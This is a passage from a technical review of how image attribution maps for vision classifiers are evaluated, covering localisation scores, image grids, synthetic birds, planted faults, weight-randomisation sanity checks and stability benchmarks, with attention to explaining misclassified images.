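*Learn to Rank* comes closest to comparing correct and incorrect predictions. It gives separate averages for maps of the predicted class and maps of the labelled class, over the 50,000 validation images and three fills. These averages can differ only because of misclassified images.

| Method, on ViT-B/16 | Deletion, predicted | Deletion, labelled | Insertion, predicted | Insertion, labelled |
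|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.269 | 0.498 | 0.464 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.517 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.128 | 0.611 | 0.566 |
| AHA with three adjustment steps | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.649 | 0.600 |

For all four, switching to the labelled class improves deletion and worsens insertion, but the lower probability of that class on misclassified images could explain both changes. Apart from these averages, *Learn to Rank* provides only examples as evidence on the classifier's errors. In one, a misclassified picture of a can opener, the AHA map highlights bottle caps more clearly than the other maps do. Hiding the caps and running the classifier again would show whether they caused the mistake.

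## Comparison with known locations: object boxes, image grids and planted cues

Localisation scores compare an attribution map with a region marked in advance. They leave the image intact, which avoids the fills and unfamiliar pictures that complicate removal tests, but they require knowing where the evidence should lie. An object's box marks the right place only if the network relied on that object. Some researchers therefore build images, or even whole networks, for which they know what could have affected the answer.

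### Scoring a map against a box

The pointing game takes the highest point of a map and counts a hit if that point lies on the marked object. The score for a set of images is the share of hits. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, describe two alternatives that use more of the map. The energy-based pointing game divides the sum of the map's values inside the marked region by their sum over the whole image. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the highlighted pixels $E$ with the marked region $G$:

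$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|E\cap G|}{|E\cup G|}$$

It is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap.

Box localisation turns the map into a rectangle by keeping only the pixels above a threshold and drawing a box around the largest connected patch. It then computes the rectangle's IoU with the annotators' box. Under the ImageNet competition rules, an answer is correct if the IoU is above 0.5 and the class is right.

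Suppose a map has 16 cells, and the object's box covers the four in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&\mathbf{10}&\mathbf{6}&6\\0&\mathbf{2}&\mathbf{2}&4\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The highest value, 10, is inside the box, so the map scores a hit in the pointing game. The box contains 20 of the 30 units of weight, so the energy-based score is 0.67. The box localisation result depends on the threshold. At half the maximum, three cells remain (10, 6 and 6). Two of them are in the box, and the rectangle and the box together cover five cells, so the IoU is 0.4 and the map fails. At 15% of the maximum, the threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used for Grad-CAM, six cells remain. The IoU is then 4/6, or 0.67, and the map passes.

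Selvaraju and colleagues reported a localisation error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16's first guesses, compared with 61.12% for plain gradient maps. Both figures include the 30.38% of images that VGG-16 misclassified, which count as errors whatever their maps look like. Excluding those images gives an error of 37.5% for Grad-CAM and 44.2% for plain gradient maps.

The same correction also reverses the comparison between Grad-CAM and its predecessor, CAM, which requires a modified network. CAM had a slightly higher error, 57.20%, but its network misclassified 33.40% of the images. On the rest, CAM's rectangles were wrong only 35.7% of the time. Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from the better classifier rather than from better maps.

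### When the box marks the wrong place

These scores assume that the network relied only on the labelled object. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that networks also use the context. If a network recognises hammers by the workbench, a faithful map scores worse than a method that ignores the network and outlines the most prominent object. Brandt and colleagues add that even when the network uses only the object, marking the whole object is a rough guide to what the network used, because an animal classifier may rely more on the face than on the tail.

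ReImageNet, the relabelled validation set, also gives an idea of how much context matters. When Volkov and colleagues cropped tightly around all 96,051 annotated objects instead of only the largest in each image, EVA-02 classified 58% of the crops correctly. They could enlarge 38,628 of the crops without touching another annotated object, and when they enlarged these as far as possible, accuracy on them was 78%. Some of the tight crops show tiny objects that would be hard to recognise in any case, so the difference is not due only to context.

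On a misclassified image, the box usually belongs to a class the network did not predict. If the network predicts "tennis ball" for the photograph labelled "pomeranian", a faithful map highlights the ball but counts as a miss against the dog's box. A map for "pomeranian" can score a hit, but it doesn't explain the network's prediction. The box is less of a problem for fine-grained errors, where the evidence for both classes should lie on the labelled object, but a hit then gives little information about what led to the mistake.

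Selvaraju and colleagues extended the pointing game to classes that are absent from the picture. The original game uses only maps for classes that the annotators marked. They instead made a map for each of the network's five highest-ranked classes and rejected a class if its map's highest value was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. On a network adapted to COCO, a dataset in which annotators marked many kinds of object per photograph, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and a rival method, c-MWP, scored 60.30%.

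The extension penalises methods that highlight something for every class. This makes sense for a class that the network ranked fifth with little support, but it is a poor test for confident mistakes. If the network predicts "shovel" and the picture contains no shovel, something in the picture still raised the score for "shovel". A faithful map should highlight it, but the extended game counts a blank map as a hit.

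ReImageNet's boxes for several classes per image would solve part of the problem, because a ball beside a labelled dog can have its own box. But predicting "tennis ball" then counts as correct. In a real mistake, the predicted class is absent from the picture, so it has no box, however complete the annotations are.

The new boxes could still help sort real mistakes by cause. A map for the wrong class might fall on an object that resembles that class. It might also fall outside every box, which would suggest that the network relied on the surroundings, and one could then crop these away and check whether the mistake disappears. The annotations limit this approach, however. Volkov and colleagues asked for boxes only around objects that stand out on first viewing, with a moderate margin, and used one box for groups of five or more. Objects outside the 1,000 classes have no box, so a map that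 misses every box may still highlight an object.

### Grids and mosaics of photographs

Researchers can avoid boxes altogether by combining several photographs into one image. Rao and colleagues use a test from earlier work, the grid pointing game, which arranges four images from different classes in a square. They choose validation images that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. They then make a map for one of the four classes and measure how much of its positive weight falls in the right cell. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive weight at pixel $p$, the score for cell $x_i$ is

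$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}.$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its weight evenly scores 0.25.

This test still assumes that only the photograph of a given class affects the score for that class, but the network processes all four photographs together. In one grid, two cells showed different kinds of dog, and features of the second dog affected the score for the first dog's class. A map that highlights both dogs is accurate in this case but loses points for highlighting the second.

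Rao and colleagues designed a stricter test, DiFull, in which the score for one cell cannot depend on the other three. The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each cell has its own classification layers. Any weight that a map puts on the other three cells must therefore be wrong. The researchers also place a second photograph of the target class in the opposite corner. A method that finds objects of the right class, whether or not the network used them, will highlight both photographs.

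Methods also differ in how much of the network they explain. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part from the final convolutional layer onwards, whereas gradient methods go back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues therefore tested every method at several depths of VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with 2,000 maps per method for each test.

On ordinary grids, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did badly at the pixel level, where positive weight was nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from working at that layer, where the task is easier. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every depth, but only with settings that favour positive contributions. Rewriting a network in an equivalent form can also make this method give high scores to pixels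 that have no influence on the answer.

The methods ranked differently on DiFull. The gradient methods were nearly perfect because, by design, the score's gradient with respect to a disconnected cell is zero. Grad-CAM did worse than on ordinary grids. It averages the gradients over the whole feature map, so it highlighted both photographs of the target class, although only one could affect the score. RISE did poorly on both tests because pixels outside the right cell often share a random mask with pixels inside it and receive the same credit. However, Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks per map, while the original RISE experiments used 4,000 or 8,000, so more masks may reduce some of this noise.

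Passing DiFull is a minimum requirement, since the test does not measure whether a map highlights the right things within the correct cell. A map that looks like noise in that cell can still get a nearly perfect score.

Blurring closed most of the gap between pixel-level gradient maps and Grad-CAM. On VGG-19, heavily blurred Integrated Gradients maps even beat Grad-CAM on ordinary grids. Song and colleagues had found that blurring also improves ROAR and ROAD results, and they treated this as a bias in those tests. Blurring is easier to justify for the grid score, which counts only positive weight and so includes random positive values even when neighbouring negative values would cancel them out. Blurring combines neighbouring values before the score is calculated, which leaves something closer to each area's net contribution. But it did not help gradient times input on networks with batch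 normalisation, a common step that recentres the values between layers.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, make use of negative weight as well. Their mosaics contain two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. They treat the map like a classifier that has to separate the two groups:

| | Photographs of the target class | Other photographs |
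|---|---|---|
| Positive weight | true positive (tp) | false positive (fp) |
| Negative weight | false negative (fn) | true negative (tn) |

From these totals they calculate the usual measures for classifiers, including

$$\text{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+fp},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{tn}{tn+fp}.$$

Suppose a map puts 60 units of positive weight on the target photographs, and 20 units of positive weight and 10 of negative weight on the others. Its precision is 0.75, but its specificity is only 0.33.

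Fresz and colleagues used 10,000 mosaics, ten for each ImageNet class. Layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP did best overall on ResNet-50 and VGG-11. SHAP estimates each region's average contribution across different combinations of present and absent regions. Integrated Gradients scored close to 0.5 on most measures, about as well as random guessing. B-cos, a type of network designed to produce its own maps, had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because its maps contain hardly any negative weight. No method did well on every measure, and the best average specificity for ResNet-50 was below 0.6. Low specificity is not always a fault, because a photograph of mashed potato, for example, may have no effect on the score for "lorikeet" and should then get neither positive nor negative weight.

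For ResNet-50, the precision ranking of the methods was fairly consistent from one ImageNet mosaic to the next, with an agreement of 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For VGG-11, the agreement was below 0.6. Consistent scores can still be misleading. Fresz and colleagues note that a map with a single highlighted pixel could get a perfect score. They also warn about a network that recognises a class by a background unique to that class. Its maps would score well because the background lies in the right photographs, even though the network ignores the object.

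Low scores can also come from the network rather than the map. Precision was much lower for mosaics of two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog than for mosaics of cats and sports cars. Confusion between similar classes is the most common kind of error on ImageNet, so mosaics are least informative for the mistakes that most often need explaining.

### Artificial birds and a network built by hand

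An image grid establishes which photograph matters but not which part of it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with a dataset of computer-drawn birds. Each of its 50 species is a different combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the software can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not out of distribution. During training, every species that fits an incomplete bird's remaining parts counts as correct. Redrawing the bird avoids having to choose what to put in place of the removed part, but this is only possible for drawings.

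To measure how well a map ranks the parts, Hesse and colleagues add up its values within each part. They then remove the parts one at a time, record how far the target logit changes, and calculate the rank correlation $\rho_n$ between the two lists for image $n$. Averaged over $N$ images and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\text{SD}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

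so 0.5 means no relationship. In other tests, they keep only the parts that the map marks as important and check whether the answer stays the same, or remove those parts and check whether it changes. They also compare maps for two different species, each of which shares two parts with the bird in the picture, to see whether each map highlights the right parts.

The study covers 24 combinations of networks and methods. Integrated Gradients had the best average result among the methods that work with any network. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. Every method had difficulty ranking the parts by importance, and the order of the methods changed between networks. BagNet, a network that applies a linear classifier to each small patch of the image separately and averages the results, had the highest overall score. Hesse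 and colleagues suggest that a map of separate contributions suits such a network particularly well.

Integrated Gradients therefore did well on the birds but close to chance on the mosaics. Part of the reason may be that the bird test sums the values within each body part, which lets positive and negative noise cancel, whereas the mosaic measures count positive and negative weight separately. The benefit of blurring on grids fits this explanation, but no study has tested it by scoring the same maps both ways.

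How far the results apply to photographs is uncertain. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their birds do not reflect all the difficulties of real images, and they recommend also testing on natural images. When they tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, the results changed little because the networks learned to ignore them. They also say that their findings appear to carry over to real data, since several agree with earlier work, but this is weak support because the earlier tests had their own problems. A bigger difference is that only five parts determine a bird's species, while an ImageNet classifier can use textures, lighting and scenery that nobody has listed.

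One of the bird tests requires a map to include enough parts to identify the species. It leaves out misclassified images, because a network that got the species wrong may not have used such a set of parts. Removing single parts doesn't require a correct prediction, so a researcher could remove each part of a misclassified bird in turn to see which one had raised the wrong species' score. This would provide a reference for explanations of errors. However, Hesse and colleagues define their maps for the labelled species rather than the predicted one.

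Brandt and colleagues go further and set the weights of a small network by hand. It recognises five classes from combinations of tiny patterns, so they can work out what each pixel contributed. For pixels that raise the score, guided backpropagation had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.76, where recall measures how fully the map captures the true contributions. SmoothGrad did almost equally well. For pixels that lower the score, the two methods had a precision of only 0.44 and 0.47.

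Even with complete knowledge of this network, the correct map depends partly on a convention. Some classes require only one of two patterns. If both are present, Brandt and colleagues divide the credit between them. A removal test would at first give neither pattern any credit, because removing either one alone would leave the score unchanged.

### Planted faults in networks

Another approach keeps real photographs but introduces a fault whose cause the researchers know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault and examined the maps produced by 15 attribution methods.

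| Fault | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | all training birds against a sky, all dogs in a bamboo forest | weight on the background |
| Mislabelled training images | labels flipped for 10% of the training set | almost the same maps as with correct labels |
| Reset weights | learned weights of VGG-16 replaced with starting values, from the top layer down | hardly any change at first for some methods |
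| Unfamiliar images | clothing pictures given to networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet | maps that looked similar but ranked the pixels differently |

The network for the first fault was trained to tell birds from dogs. It correctly classified 97% of pictures of empty sky or bamboo, so it had learned to use the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps with two reference maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

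Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a reference with all the weight on the background. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.08 and 0.06. VarGrad was one of the two methods that had clearly beaten a random ranking in ROAR, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another. The second reference weights the background according to the map that the same method produces for the empty scene. All the methods scored at least 0.78 against it, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. This comparison is more lenient because each method's own output is part of its reference.

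The maps therefore revealed this fault, at least to someone who suspected the background. But the test images showed each animal against its usual background, so the network was mostly right for a bad reason. Images of animals against unusual backgrounds, such as a dog against the sky, would have been a better test for explanations of mistakes.

Flipped labels changed the maps very little. Adebayo and colleagues took training images with flipped labels and compared their maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels, and the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is understandable, because the animal is the relevant part of the picture whichever label it has, but it means a developer could not recognise a labelling error from the map alone.

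Visual inspection can be misleading, as the unfamiliar images show. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothing, its plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation between the pixel scores was practically zero. Two maps can therefore show a similar outline of a garment while ranking the importance of pixels very differently.

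### What the participants relied on

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's answers and maps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

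The study included a sound ResNet-50 and four faulty conditions. One network had its last layer reset, and another was trained on completely random labels. A third was trained on images that showed each breed against its own background, such as Great Pyrenees on snow and beagles in a canyon. In the last condition, the sound network was given images of breeds absent from its training data.

Participants firmly rejected the networks with a reset layer or random labels, and the network tested on unknown breeds. In all three cases, they based their decision mainly on the networks' wrong answers and rarely on the maps.

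The network with the planted backgrounds was different because its test images had the same backgrounds. Its answers would therefore have looked right, and only the maps could reveal the fault. The average ratings were as follows.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

For each method, most participants said that the maps of the faulty network did not highlight the part they expected. With plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps, they also rated it lower than the sound network, but did not reject it as clearly as the other faulty networks. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher than the sound network. People may therefore not act on a fault even when a map shows it.

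The participants could easily recognise wrong answers because they had seen a guide to the breeds and many people know dogs. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on maps in a field they know less about. The participants also judged a whole network and did not have to work out why a particular answer was wrong. A map of a misclassified image should help with that second task.

### Cues that the user does not know about

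In the tests described so far, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, investigated what happens when the user does not. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a network was faulty, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted it as faulty only if this switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

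The classifier gets most of these switched images wrong for a known reason. A faithful map for the wrong class should highlight the tag, so the procedure could directly test explanations of errors.

On images that contained a tag or stripes, the maps for the associated class highlighted the cue. They were less effective for the blurred background, which has no distinct shape. On images without the cue, the maps from faulty and sound networks were too similar to raise clear suspicion. Some maps also falsely suggested that a sound network relied on the cue. The more recent test in *Learn to Rank*, which planted a white circle on sunglasses, was of the easier kind because the researchers knew to look for the circle.

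These results suggest that misclassified images are a good place to look for unknown cues. If a visible cue caused the mistake, it is in the image, and the class to explain is the predicted one. But because of the false alarms, a highlighted tag is only a possible cause until someone removes it and checks whether the prediction changes.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned only one of two groups about possible cues in advance. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the network's answers. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped participants detect the fault. With the warning, there was evidence of a benefit only for TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user specifies, and only when the cue was visible.

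*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score that measures how well explanations of any type do this. The score can show that explanations contain a trace of the cue, but not that a person would notice it.

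## Tests that alter the network or the image slightly

With a planted cue, researchers know which part of an image the map should highlight, but few classifiers contain one. Two other kinds of test don't require that knowledge. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes, as it should. The other alters the image slightly, without changing the network's answer, and checks whether the map stays the same. Neither requires a correct prediction, so researchers could apply both to misclassified images.

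### Replacing the learned weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the layer that produces the logits down towards the pixels, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own, with similar results.

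Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps looked the same however much of the network was random. This weakens Selvaraju and colleagues' evidence that errors can have reasonable explanations, since their four examples used Guided Grad-CAM.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In their maps of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after several stages. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to about zero almost immediately. The same pixels still had large values, but whether they counted for or against the class had become random.

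A related test checks whether maps depend on the link between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. They used only small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, not ImageNet. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive weight to most of each digit.

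The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. A possible reason can be seen in a one-layer network, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter responses in the surrounding 3 by 3 block are positive. The pattern of positive responses is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, even if the filter is random. A viewer may therefore mistake the outline of an object for the reason behind the prediction.

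*When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes such failures to modified rules for passing signals backwards. Under many of these rules, the signal converges to nearly the same pattern on its way down, whatever the upper layers contribute. Methods that use the true gradient, or only the network's outputs, do not have this problem. The problem still affects new methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that maps from SplitLRP, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

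### Signs, zeros and noise

The result of the check depends on how similarity is measured. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied to an earlier version of the study, which had found that on handwritten digits Integrated Gradients hardly responded to random weights. This was partly because the study ignored the signs of the scores, and partly because nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black reference image, these pixels always score zero, and so many shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1.

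When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and when they kept the signs it fell to zero. The remaining 0.4 also comes from the image rather than the network. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the brightness of each pixel, so with random weights its map is roughly the image times random numbers, and two such maps of the same image have an average correlation of 0.424. Sundararajan had helped invent the method, but he and Taly were careful not to claim in their reply that its maps are trustworthy.

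Similarity measures can also favour maps that contain no information. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, the measure of visual similarity. For maps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average and SSIM is close to zero, which is the best possible result in this test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods may have done well partly for this reason.

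Two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared the maps built into a medical image classifier before and after full randomisation. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that they barely changed, but the most important 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. In the experiment on Inception v3, Grad-CAM likewise passed on visual inspection, although its SSIM values were about as high as those of the methods that failed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM from its randomisation test because of the problems that Binder and colleagues found.

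### What survives in a partly random network

A map may also stay similar because the network has only partly changed. Suppose the lower layers filter out the lake in a photograph of a fish. If only the upper layers are randomised, the network's output still does not depend on the lake, so a faithful map should give the lake no weight before or after randomisation. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) likewise argues that a partly randomised network can still make meaningful predictions, so a similar map does not necessarily mean the explanation method is flawed.

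When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the old ones, because ResNets have skip connections that carry the output of one layer past the next. A faithful map should therefore hardly change, and a map that changes a lot is probably worse.

Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay dominant when the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues prove that if one of two equally large groups of responses is at least ten times as strong as the other, there is at most about a 3% chance that the strong group contributes positively to the next layer and the weak group contributes even more. Regions with strong responses will therefore usually stay prominent in the map.

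Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation check with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, replacing the 30 highest-ranked squares with blur. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse on the randomisation check. Several of the researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, and the results of removal tests depend on what replaces the removed squares. The comparison therefore does not establish which ranking is right, but it is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation check only to decide whether a map responds to the weights at all.

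The result of comparing maps for a trained and an untrained network also depends on the task. Most ImageNet photographs have one prominent object in the centre, which both maps may highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but highlighted both photographs for an untrained one.

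Guided backpropagation thus passes if the task is suitable. However, the evidence is a set of example maps rather than measured similarities. Explaining a fine-grained error would also require finding the relevant detail on one object, which is harder than choosing between two photographs.

### Revised checks and what a pass means

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revisions to the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, which destroys the strong responses in the lower layers first. On ImageNet, averaging made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad look less sensitive to the weights but hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between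 methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

Efficient MPRT avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. It calculates how much the complexity $\xi$ of the map rises when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. A map does not score higher merely for being noisy from the start, but the score does not depend on where the values are in the image. If random weights moved all the highlighting from a dog to the grass without changing the values, the score would be zero.

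The new rankings differ considerably from the old ones. Efficient MPRT places guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. In some settings it also ranks a random map slightly above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues tested the reliability of all three checks by making both minor and disruptive changes to images and networks. On ImageNet, every check scored between 0.52 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and the revised versions were not always better than the original.

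The maps from every method tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so as a yes-or-no test the check rules out few methods. Passing shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it shows what the network relied on. For example, if every map were reversed so that the most important pixels came last, the rank correlation between any two maps would stay the same. The reversed maps would therefore pass whenever the originals did.

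*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) also suggests that a map that depends more on a network's weights does not necessarily highlight the expected region better. The study tested 11 networks on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. Pretraining a network on other images made its maps depend more on the learned weights, but did not consistently bring them closer to the regions that annotators had marked.

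Failing a test is more informative than passing it, at least when the network's behaviour has changed. If the map for "shovel" stays the same after random weights replace everything the network learned about shovels, the map cannot explain why the network mistook a hammer for a shovel.

### When a map should stay the same

The opposite kind of test leaves the network's behaviour unchanged and checks whether the map also stays the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version by Kindermans and colleagues that shifts the input and adjusts the network to compensate. For a linear score $w\cdot x+b$, adding $m$ to the input and subtracting $w\cdot m$ from $b$ leaves the score unchanged. The plain gradient also stays the same, but gradient times input changes from $w_i x_i$ to $w_i(x_i+m_i)$. The gradient-times-input map therefore depends partly on which colour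 the programmer encodes as zero.

Slight changes to a photograph are harder to interpret, because they may also change which features the network relies on. If noise hides the stripes of a tiger cat, the network may rely on the ears instead, and a faithful map should then highlight the ears. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) criticises older measures for comparing the change in the map only with the change in the input, and proposes comparing it with the change in the network's behaviour, including its internal responses. A large change in the map is then a problem only if the network's responses have hardly changed.

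### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, use a simpler filter. Their benchmark, FASS, from April 2026, keeps an image only if the network predicts the same class before and after the alteration. If $f$ gives the logits and $\tau$ is the alteration, the condition is

$$\arg\max f(x)=\arg\max f(\tau(x)).$$

The five alterations are a 15-degree rotation, a shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. For each remaining pair, FASS compares the two maps in three ways:

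- SSIM measures whether they look alike.
- Rank agreement is the rank correlation $\rho$ between their values, rescaled to $(\rho+1)/2$ so that it lies between 0 and 1.
- Top-100 overlap divides the number of values that are among the 100 highest in both maps by the number that are among the 100 highest in at least one. Each map has 150,528 values.

The FASS score is the average of the three. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested four methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny (a newer convolutional network) and the transformer ViT-B/16. One method, GradientSHAP, is related to Integrated Gradients and averages gradients at random points between reference images and the photograph. The table gives their averages for ImageNet.

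| Method | SSIM | Rank agreement | Top-100 overlap | FASS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The order was the same on two other datasets. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of network. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM differed by 0.265 on ImageNet, while the largest difference between networks for any one method was 0.09.

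Because of the rescaling, a rank agreement of 0.5 means no correlation. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21, so the pixel rankings before and after the alteration were only weakly related. Grad-CAM's score corresponds to a correlation of 0.93. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its advantage may come largely from its coarse grid, which smooths out small changes. They also point out that a method can be perfectly stable and still highlight irrelevant features. An edge detector, for example, would probably do well on this test although it ignores the network.

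Some of the exact figures conflict, so they should be read with caution. The paper reports that 63.3% of ImageNet pairs passed the filter on average, but the highest pass rates it gives for the five alterations, on any network and dataset, average only 41%. It also reports an average Grad-CAM score of 0.722 on ImageNet, which is below the 0.790 it gives elsewhere as Grad-CAM's lowest score on any of the four networks.

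Rotations and shifts gave an average score of 0.497, compared with 0.557 for brightness and noise, but the paper describes no step that undoes the rotation or shift in the second map before comparing it with the first. A map should rotate with its object, yet FASS would count that rotation as instability.

### Consistency and sensitivity

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji reverse rotations, shifts and mirror images before comparing the maps for the original and altered images. Their consistency measure is the average SSIM between the two maps. Like FASS, it uses only pairs with the same prediction. They also trained their networks on the same kinds of alteration, so the altered images resembled the training data.

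Their second measure, sensitivity, uses pairs in which the prediction changes, either because of an alteration or because they compare the finished network with an earlier stage of its training. It is one minus the average SSIM, so it rewards maps that change. Earlier training stages are more realistic than random weights, since they are networks that a developer could actually encounter. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

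$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE score is 0. A method that produces fresh noise each time has high sensitivity but very low consistency, so it also scores close to 0. Combining the two requirements is an improvement because noise can do well on randomisation checks and fixed maps can do well on stability tests.

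Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on eight networks and five datasets, none of them ImageNet. Grad-CAM had the best overall score, 64.7%, but it led by only 1.4 percentage points over BlurIG, a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image. Grad-CAM did poorly on some fine-grained tasks. For a ResNet-50 that identified bird species, it scored 44.0%, while Integrated Gradients scored 60.1%. The researchers suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas too large to show small differences.

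Sensitivity is a sound measure only if a new prediction requires a new map, which is doubtful for similar classes. A network may use the same patch of feathers to identify two species of bird, and its prediction may change because of a detail within that patch. The two maps should then be similar, but the method gets a worse COSE score for it. Sensitivity also mixes two effects, since a map may change because the network reached its prediction differently or only because the map now explains another class.

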